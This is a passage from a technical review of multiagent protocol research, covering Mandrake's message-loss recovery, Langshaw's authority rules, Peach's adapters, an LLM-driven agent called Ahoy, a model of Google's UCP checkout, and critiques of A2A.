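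Patient sent more messages with recovery, between 1,000 and 3,000 in total. This is consistent with the number expected for retry, where a reminder to Doctor has to restart the whole chain. If each attempt succeeds 42 percent of the time, Patient needs about 2.4 messages per enactment. These messages fit into 1,000 to 1,080 packets because Patient sends its reminders in batches and the adapter combines those for the same receiver.

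Patient never needed more messages with checkpoint than with retry, and the advantage was largest when only Doctor's messages were unreliable. In that case, Doctor's copy sometimes reached Patient when the original failed to reach Pharmacist, and Patient could then use its own reliable connection. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in a short summary also titled *Mandrake*, call the difference in completion rates in this case their most dramatic result. However, checkpointing requires Doctor to send twice as many messages even when nothing goes wrong. It therefore makes most sense where the other party needs a copy anyway, or where sending one takes almost no resources.

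The system completed roughly 2,000 enactments per second without loss, but only a few hundred with it. Much of this drop comes from how the experiment was set up. A run ends when its last enactment finishes, so a single lost message adds at least the one-second wait to a run that would otherwise take about half a second.

### Would a comparison be a category error?

The experiment shows that the recovery patterns work in a small protocol with cooperative agents, but it provides little evidence about how they would work on real networks. The simulation dropped messages individually, whereas a network drops packets, so all the reminders in a packet would be lost together. Real losses also tend to come in bursts. The highest loss rate was deliberately extreme, since UDP rarely loses more than a few percent of packets.

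More importantly, the experiment includes no rival system. Christie and colleagues argue that a comparison might use poor versions of each approach, and that it would "make a category error" because Mandrake supports recovery based on the application's meaning, while its main competitors work in the infrastructure. The second argument is correct about what each approach can guarantee, since no configuration of TCP can get a prescription filled if Doctor forgets to write it.

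One could still compare performance by running the same agents with the same reminders over both TCP and UDP, and measuring how quickly patients get their medicine and how much traffic this takes. Saltzer and colleagues leave this question to measurement. The Mandrake paper predicts that redundant guarantees in the network will likely reduce performance.

The group had already run a similar test for Protocols over Things, its earlier model for networked devices. Christie reports that the test used a logistics protocol in which a merchant, a wrapper, a labeler and a packer prepare orders. The merchant created an order of one to four items every 5 milliseconds, and software on a single Linux computer dropped packets at random. The test compared UDP, with and without retries by the agents, to two settings of MQTT, a messaging system that runs over TCP. One setting delivers each message at most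 once and the other exactly once. Each variant ran for ten one-minute periods at every loss rate.

UDP with retries packed more items per second than either MQTT variant at every loss rate. MQTT's throughput changed little up to 20 percent loss, then fell sharply, and dropped to zero beyond 50 percent. Christie attributes the difference to efficiency, saying that the agents detect losses without acknowledgments and that a delay in one enactment doesn't hold up the others.

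This is better evidence on performance than the Mandrake experiment, but it isn't conclusive. MQTT passes messages through a central broker, so the test didn't isolate the effect of TCP. The agents that used MQTT also had no retries of their own, so nobody tested reminders on top of a reliable network, which seems the most natural choice for a cautious developer.

### Jason, Erlang and service meshes

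Christie and colleagues compare Mandrake with other tools by argument, not measurement. Jason, the agent language that Orpheus later extended, has no built-in support for application-level recovery. A programmer can write timeouts and retries by hand for each message, but this code can soon outgrow the agent's main logic. Jason's plans do suit the approach, because they can respond to whatever the agent currently believes, so a recovery can enter the program at any point. A library could add the missing recovery support.

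Erlang, a language for fault-tolerant systems, organizes processes into hierarchies in which a supervisor restarts any process that fails. A supervisor can restart a crashed Pharmacist, but it has no error to detect if Pharmacist is running normally and never received the prescription. Mandrake handles the lost prescription but can't restart a crashed agent. Reminders don't help either if Pharmacist is waiting for its supplier. In that case, the protocol needs a message that Pharmacist can use to report the delay.

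A service mesh, such as Istio, places a proxy beside each component of an application and lets the proxy retry failed requests, which spares developers from writing retry code. In the Bungie article, Christie and colleagues call this approach a step in the wrong direction because it hides faults from the application. Their objection is strongest where recovery requires a choice. A proxy can repeat a request to Doctor, but it has no basis for deciding that Patient should now take its copy of the prescription to Pharmacist.

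### What Mandrake leaves out

Recovery assumes that disruptions are temporary and that agents cooperate with the recovery policies. The Bungie article states both assumptions and treats them as reasonable because reliable networks need them too. However, assuming that independent parties will cooperate is riskier than assuming that a physical connection will work.

The continue pattern also creates a new opportunity for fraud. In the original Treatment protocol, Pharmacist receives prescriptions only from Doctor, but the extended protocol lets Patient supply one too. Patient's adapter would allow this only if Patient had learned *Rx* from someone else, but a dishonest patient without an adapter could invent a prescription, just as Bob could invent a price. A real pharmacy would need a further safeguard, such as Doctor's digital signature on the prescription, which Mandrake doesn't provide.

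Mandrake also leaves restarting crashed agents to other tools. Bungie sketches how an agent could resume from its recorded history if its internal data also survive. If a doctor or pharmacist never comes back, Patient might choose another, but Christie and colleagues list replacing unresponsive parties as future work. They also list multicast, in which one message goes to many receivers, partly because BSPL handles some kinds of multicast and streaming poorly.

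Mandrake's most serious practical omission may be congestion control. TCP slows down when a network is overloaded, but plain UDP doesn't. If thousands of agents respond to delays by sending reminders, they add traffic to a network that is already overloaded. Christie and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to congestion collapse and that the problem may not show up in simple simulations. They propose that the adapter estimate delays and slow its sending accordingly, possibly using TCP's method by default.

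Three years later, Chopra and colleagues still described fault tolerance and scalability as open problems for their field. Developers have to specify Mandrake's policies themselves, though ideally an agent would work out from its commitments which messages are worth resending. Chopra and colleagues also conceded that research on engineering multiagent systems, including their own, "lacks a story" for building highly scalable ones. They suggested combining protocols with the actor model, an established way to build large systems from processes that exchange messages.

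## Does the approach carry over to other infrastructures and to language-model agents?

Kiko and Mandrake agents send messages directly to one another, and programmers write their decision-making code in Python. Many companies instead coordinate through a shared database or Web service, and many developers now want a language model to make an agent's decisions. In the 2026 work, Peach lets the same agent code run on a shared store or over messages, and Ahoy replaces Kiko's decision makers with a language model. Strabo connects Peach agents to a sample merchant program from Google.

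### Langshaw: actions and authority

Peach agents follow protocols in Langshaw, a language that Singh, Christie and Chopra (2026) describe in *Langshaw*, a paper first published in 2024. A Langshaw protocol specifies actions, such as quoting or accepting, and not the messages that carry them. The designer can imagine that all agents update one shared record, the *social state*, which is the set of actions performed so far. Here is Purchase in this style:

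| Action | Role | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| RFQ | Buyer | ID, item |
| Quote | Seller | ID, item, price |
| Accept | Buyer | ID, item, price, address |
| Reject | Buyer | ID, Quote |
| Instruct | Seller | ID, Accept, item, address, fee |
| Deliver | Shipper | ID, Instruct, item, address |

Attributes take the place of BSPL's parameters, and each still has only one value per enactment. An action can have another action as an attribute. For example, if Quote is an attribute of Buyer's reject action, Buyer can reject only after a Quote.

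The designer ranks the roles that may set each attribute, instead of marking attributes as *in*, *out* or *nil*. Singh and his co-authors call this authority *sayso*. In Purchase, Buyer outranks Seller on the item, Seller outranks Buyer on the price, and only Buyer may set the address. Buyer can set the price if Seller doesn't try to set it in the same step, but if both try, Seller's action succeeds and Buyer's fails. Both actions can also fail. If an enactment has no item or price yet, and Seller quotes while Buyer accepts, each action tries to set both attributes. Neither succeeds, because each role outranks the other on one of them.

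The designer can also declare two kinds of conflict. A *nono* makes two actions, such as Accept and Reject, mutually exclusive. A *nogo* prevents one action from occurring after another. For example, once Reject has occurred, Seller can no longer instruct the shipper, but Instruct may occur before Reject or at the same time.

Declaring a conflict between two actions, which Langshaw calls a nono, doesn't guarantee that agents will avoid it. The Purchase protocol has a nono between Reject and Deliver, which belong to different roles. Both can't happen, because Deliver depends on Accept and Accept rules out Reject. But Singh and colleagues show that if the designer forgets the nono between Accept and Reject, Buyer can accept and later reject at the same moment as Shipper delivers, violating the remaining nono. A Langshaw protocol therefore needs a safety check as much as a BSPL protocol does.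 The group's verifier checks safety and also liveness, which took about half a second for Purchase.

### Feasible, attempted and finalized actions

Chopra, Christie and Singh (2026), in *Peach*, divide an agent into a reasoner, which the programmer writes, and an adapter. The two interact in a cycle:

1. The reasoner asks for the *feasible* actions. As with Kiko's forms, the adapter has already filled in the known values.
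2. The reasoner completes some of these actions and *attempts* them as a set. The adapter refuses the whole set if it would break the protocol. Otherwise the actions become pending.
3. At the end of a step, the adapter *finalizes* the pending actions. Some succeed and join the social state, the others fail, and the reasoner learns the outcome of each.

An agent can't build on its own pending actions, because they may still fail. The possibility of failure also weakens Kiko's rule that a set is sent as a whole or not at all. Suppose Bob has sent RFQs for a bat and a ball and, before any quote arrives, accepts both in one attempt at prices Bob chose. If Sally quotes for only the bat in the same step, the Accept for the bat fails and the Accept for the ball succeeds.

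On a shared store, the state consists of the social state *S* and a set of pending actions *Pₓ* for each agent *x*:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Agent *x* attempts a set *A* | Pₓ becomes Pₓ ∪ A |
| The adapter finalizes | S becomes S ∪ T, and every Pₓ becomes empty |

*T* contains the pending actions that no other pending action dominates. One action dominates another if their keys match, they share an attribute with no value in *S*, and the first action's role ranks higher on that attribute. Dominance doesn't depend on the values the actions give that attribute, so Buyer's Accept fails even if Seller chose the same price.

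### One price on three adapters

The price race between Bob and Sally, which made a BSPL protocol unsafe, is a good test of the three adapters. Bob has sent an RFQ for a fig and now wants to accept at a price of 10, while Sally wants to quote 20.

A *batched* adapter collects attempts on a server and finalizes them together after a delay of milliseconds to days, much as banks settle payments. If both attempts fall in the same batch, Sally's Quote succeeds and Bob's Accept fails because Sally outranks Bob on the price. Bob can then accept at 20 in a later batch. The server may also let agents see pending actions, so Sally could look at Bob's offer before quoting. Chopra and colleagues compare this to a tenant's right of first refusal but warn that traders in financial markets could use it to exploit lower-ranked parties.

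An *instantaneous* adapter finalizes each attempt as it arrives, for example in a database transaction. Each attempt contains only one agent's actions, so no other agent's action can dominate it and the ranking has no effect. If Bob's Accept arrives first, the price is 10 and Sally can no longer quote 20, but if Sally's Quote arrives first, the price is 20.

The message-based adapter has no shared store. A compiler translates the Langshaw protocol into BSPL and adds the messages needed for coordination, which the programmer never sees. Because Bob ranks below Sally on the price, Bob's adapter holds the Accept back and sends Sally a request to set the price. What happens next depends on Sally:

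- If Sally has already quoted 20, the Quote reaches Bob and Bob's adapter marks the pending Accept as failed. Bob can then accept at 20.
- If Sally has not set a price, Sally's adapter approves the request and Bob's adapter sends the Accept at 10.

Sally cannot both approve the request and send a Quote. The compiler gives both messages a hidden parameter, *go_price*, marked *out*, so sending either one blocks the other. Buy and Reject exclude each other in the same way through *done*.

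All three adapters produce a single price, which improves on the original race, but they may produce different prices from the same agents. With the first adapter, Sally's higher rank protects her until the batch ends. With the second it never protects her, and with the third it protects her only until Bob's request arrives. Chopra and his co-authors write that developers can switch adapters without affecting an agent's reasoning. This is true of the code, but a company that moves from a nightly batch to a database may find that its buyers now set the prices. If only Sally should set the price, the designer must give Bob no authority over it.

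A faulty protocol can also behave differently depending on the adapter. Without the nono between Accept and Reject, a batched adapter allows Reject and Deliver to succeed together, whereas an instantaneous adapter blocks whichever comes second. Tests on a database could therefore miss a fault that appears after a switch to another infrastructure.

The Peach paper gives formal rules for the three adapters and reports prototypes of them, but it has no theorem that the adapters agree and no performance measurements. The Langshaw paper has a relevant theorem, that every run of a compiled BSPL protocol corresponds to some run of the Langshaw original, but it gives an informal argument instead of a full proof. The theorem doesn't cover the converse, and it concerns an older compiler, in which the higher-ranked role must hand over its authority before the other role can act. Peach's rules include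 no reminders like Mandrake's, so if the network loses Bob's request, the Accept may stay pending indefinitely.

### Ahoy: a language model fills in the forms

A Kiko programmer has to write new decision makers for each protocol. *Ahoy* (Joshi, Singh and Chopra, 2026) gives this job to a large language model. The user chooses the agent's roles and describes a goal in ordinary language, such as buying a pen for at most $20. Ahoy generates a prompt that contains the goal, the protocol with a comment on each message, and a short explanation of *in*, *out* and *nil*.

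Whenever something happens, Ahoy sends the model the agent's history and a numbered list of Kiko's forms. After a quote of $4 for the pen, for instance, the list contains a new RFQ, Completed, Reject and Accept. The model picks at most one form and fills in the missing values. Kiko's adapter then checks the message and sends it.

Kiko's compliance theorem holds regardless of how a decision maker reaches its decisions, so it also applies to a language model. However, Kiko's faster check doesn't detect reused IDs, and this weakness matters more with a language model because Ahoy relies on the model to supply a fresh ID for each new enactment.

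Joshi and colleagues tested Ahoy with one model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Test | What the agent did | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Received quotes of $5 and $4 for a pen and accepted the lower one | 4 | 20 s |
| Logistics | Requested labels and wrapping for orders, and recognized fragile items | 11 | 64 s |
| Both protocols at once | Bought a vase, a plate and a bat, and had them labeled, wrapped and packed, with 20 messages in total | 20 | 70 s |
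| Delivery preference, three runs | Chose express for an urgent order, standard for the cheapest option, and standard when the user had no preference | 3 per run | 35 s per run |
| Injected event | Received a request for a trolley while buying a pen, and bought the trolley within its separate budget | 6 | 14 s |

The same code handled every test, and values from one enactment never appeared in another. In the test with both protocols, the agent requested labels without waiting for the quotes because the user had already provided the destinations. The times are a poor measure of the model's speed. Three calls took 35 seconds in one test and six took 14 seconds in another, so much of the time was probably spent waiting for something other than the model.

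The adapter rejected none of the model's messages, so the runs never tested the adapter's ability to block one. They also don't show whether the model would have followed the protocol by itself, because it saw only the messages that Kiko allowed. To find out, one could show the model every message in the protocol and count its mistakes. Joshi and colleagues didn't run this baseline, perform ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) or try other models, and they list all of these as future work.

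The protocols in the appendix contain faults that the model happened not to trigger. In the delivery test, the customer should request either standard or express delivery. Joshi and colleagues write that a *nil* mark makes the two requests mutually exclusive, but neither request has one in the printed protocol. An agent could therefore send both, and it would then be unable to send either payment message, because each requires the other delivery option to be unknown. Without a payment there is no receipt, so the enactment can never finish. The printed protocol is therefore not live, and a liveness check should have found the fault before the test.

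The Purchase protocol has a similar gap. The buyer's last message, Completed, reports that it is satisfied, but the buyer may send it as soon as it knows the price. A compliant agent could therefore declare itself satisfied and stop without buying anything. The model didn't do this, presumably because it inferred the message's purpose. Such common sense is an advantage over a simple program.

It is not entirely reliable, though. When the model requested a quote for the pen, it described the item as "pen under $20 for delivery to Raleigh, NC 27606", which revealed to the seller how much its user was willing to pay. The adapter accepted this because *item* may have any value. The seller quoted $4 anyway, but a less generous seller could have used the information.

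### Strabo: a protocol for Google's checkout

Ahoy's agents dealt only with protocols from Singh's group. Companies are writing their own standards for shopping agents, including the Google-led Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) models the checkout part of UCP in Langshaw and connects Peach agents to Google's sample merchant.

In UCP, a Platform acts for the customer and a Business acts for the merchant. The Platform can create, read, update, complete or cancel a checkout through Web requests, and the Business answers each request. The specification consists of data formats, prose explanations and examples, so it leaves some of the rules implicit.

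For example, suppose Platform sends an Update to change an order and then a Complete, without waiting for a reply to the Update. If the network delays the Update, Business may process the Complete first and place an order the customer no longer wants. UCP avoids this only under the unstated assumption that Platform waits for each reply. UCP also doesn't give a checkout an identifier until Business has replied to the Create, and it doesn't specify who has authority over which field.

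Christie and colleagues also found a problem with retries. UCP requires a key on each request so that the merchant can recognize duplicates. Google's sample client generates a new random key every time. This works when the network repeats a request, but if the application itself tries again, the customer might end up with two orders.

Their main protocol, SimpleUCP, avoids the overtaking problem by leaving out Update. Platform provides all the information in one Create, and if the customer changes anything, Platform cancels the checkout and creates another. This always makes clear which version the customer is buying, but an observer can't distinguish a revision from a real cancellation. SimpleUCP also omits the payment and credential providers and represents missing optional fields with null values.

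A second version keeps Update and adds a version number as a key. This prevents one update from overwriting another but does not order them. The developer still has to choose version numbers that can be sorted and make sure the agents use the latest version.

SimpleUCP appears to contain a design mistake despite its formal rules. A checkout counts as finished only after Completed or Failed. Once Business has created the checkout, Failed is no longer possible, so a cancelled checkout can finish only if Platform later completes it, which the protocol allows. The protocol could still pass a liveness check, because a way to finish always remains. The second version counts cancellation as an ending and has a nogo from Cancel to Complete, but the nogo applies only to actions with the same version number. Christie and colleagues report no safety or liveness check for either version.

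In the demonstration, a Platform agent and a proxy for Business shared a server that held the social state. The proxy translated each action into Web requests for Google's merchant and translated the replies back into actions. A Create became two requests, because the merchant doesn't accept discounts or delivery details in the first one. The agent completed checkouts. It was 97 lines of code, compared with 915 for Google's own client, although the proxy added another 163.

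Christie and colleagues mainly conclude that a company can introduce formal protocols gradually, without replacing its existing software. The demonstration supports this for a simple checkout, though they say it did not test conformance exhaustively. It provides no evidence about decentralized operation, since the Peach agents depended on the shared server. They did not use Langshaw's support for agents with separate local records, which they leave to future work. Google's merchant ran no adapter, so Peach's rules constrained only the Platform agent and the proxy.

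They also conclude that Langshaw needs optional attributes to replace the null values. Extending the model to the rest of UCP would probably require a way to combine protocols and to assign roles while a protocol is running.

### Is Agent2Agent only delegation?

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, is a general protocol that lets one agent find another and give it a task. Joshi and colleagues argue that it makes a "cardinal error" by forcing all communication into a small set of communicative acts, which in A2A's case contains only delegation. A buyer can't simply delegate a task to an independent seller, who may prefer to negotiate. BSPL has no fixed set, so a designer can define quoting, accepting and rejecting as separate messages with their own rules.

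A2A's developers do not appear to have replied to this criticism, but their documentation partly supports it. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide from the foundation that now hosts the protocol, cites the specification's statement that A2A standardizes how one agent delegates work to another. However, the receiving agent can reject the task or ask for more information. According to *Life of a Task*, a page of A2A documentation, it can also answer with an ordinary message without creating a task.

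Two A2A agents could therefore negotiate a price in ordinary messages. But A2A's rules concern the state of a task, such as working, completed or rejected, and not the content of a negotiation, so they would not stop a buyer from accepting a price that the seller never offered. The criticism is reasonable about what the protocol can check, though it overstates the limits on what A2A agents can communicate.

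Christie and colleagues make the narrower complaint that A2A's informal specification does not make clear whether an agent may resume a cancelled task. The current version, 1.0, from March 2026, settles this because, as Ghumare explains, sending a message to a completed, failed, cancelled or rejected task now produces an error. Both the Ahoy and the Strabo papers cite A2A's website as it stood earlier, in August 2025.

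The Strabo paper is more favorable to A2A than the Ahoy paper, although Singh and Chopra co-wrote both. It treats A2A, which handles discovery and delegation, as complementary to protocols for particular kinds of business. This fits *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, in which Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) classify nine protocols and predict that several will coexist in layers, because no single one is likely to be versatile, efficient and portable at once. An information protocol could supply the business rules in such a stack. Christie and colleagues propose to model A2A's tasks in Langshaw and connect them through a proxy, as they did with UCP, but they have not yet built this.
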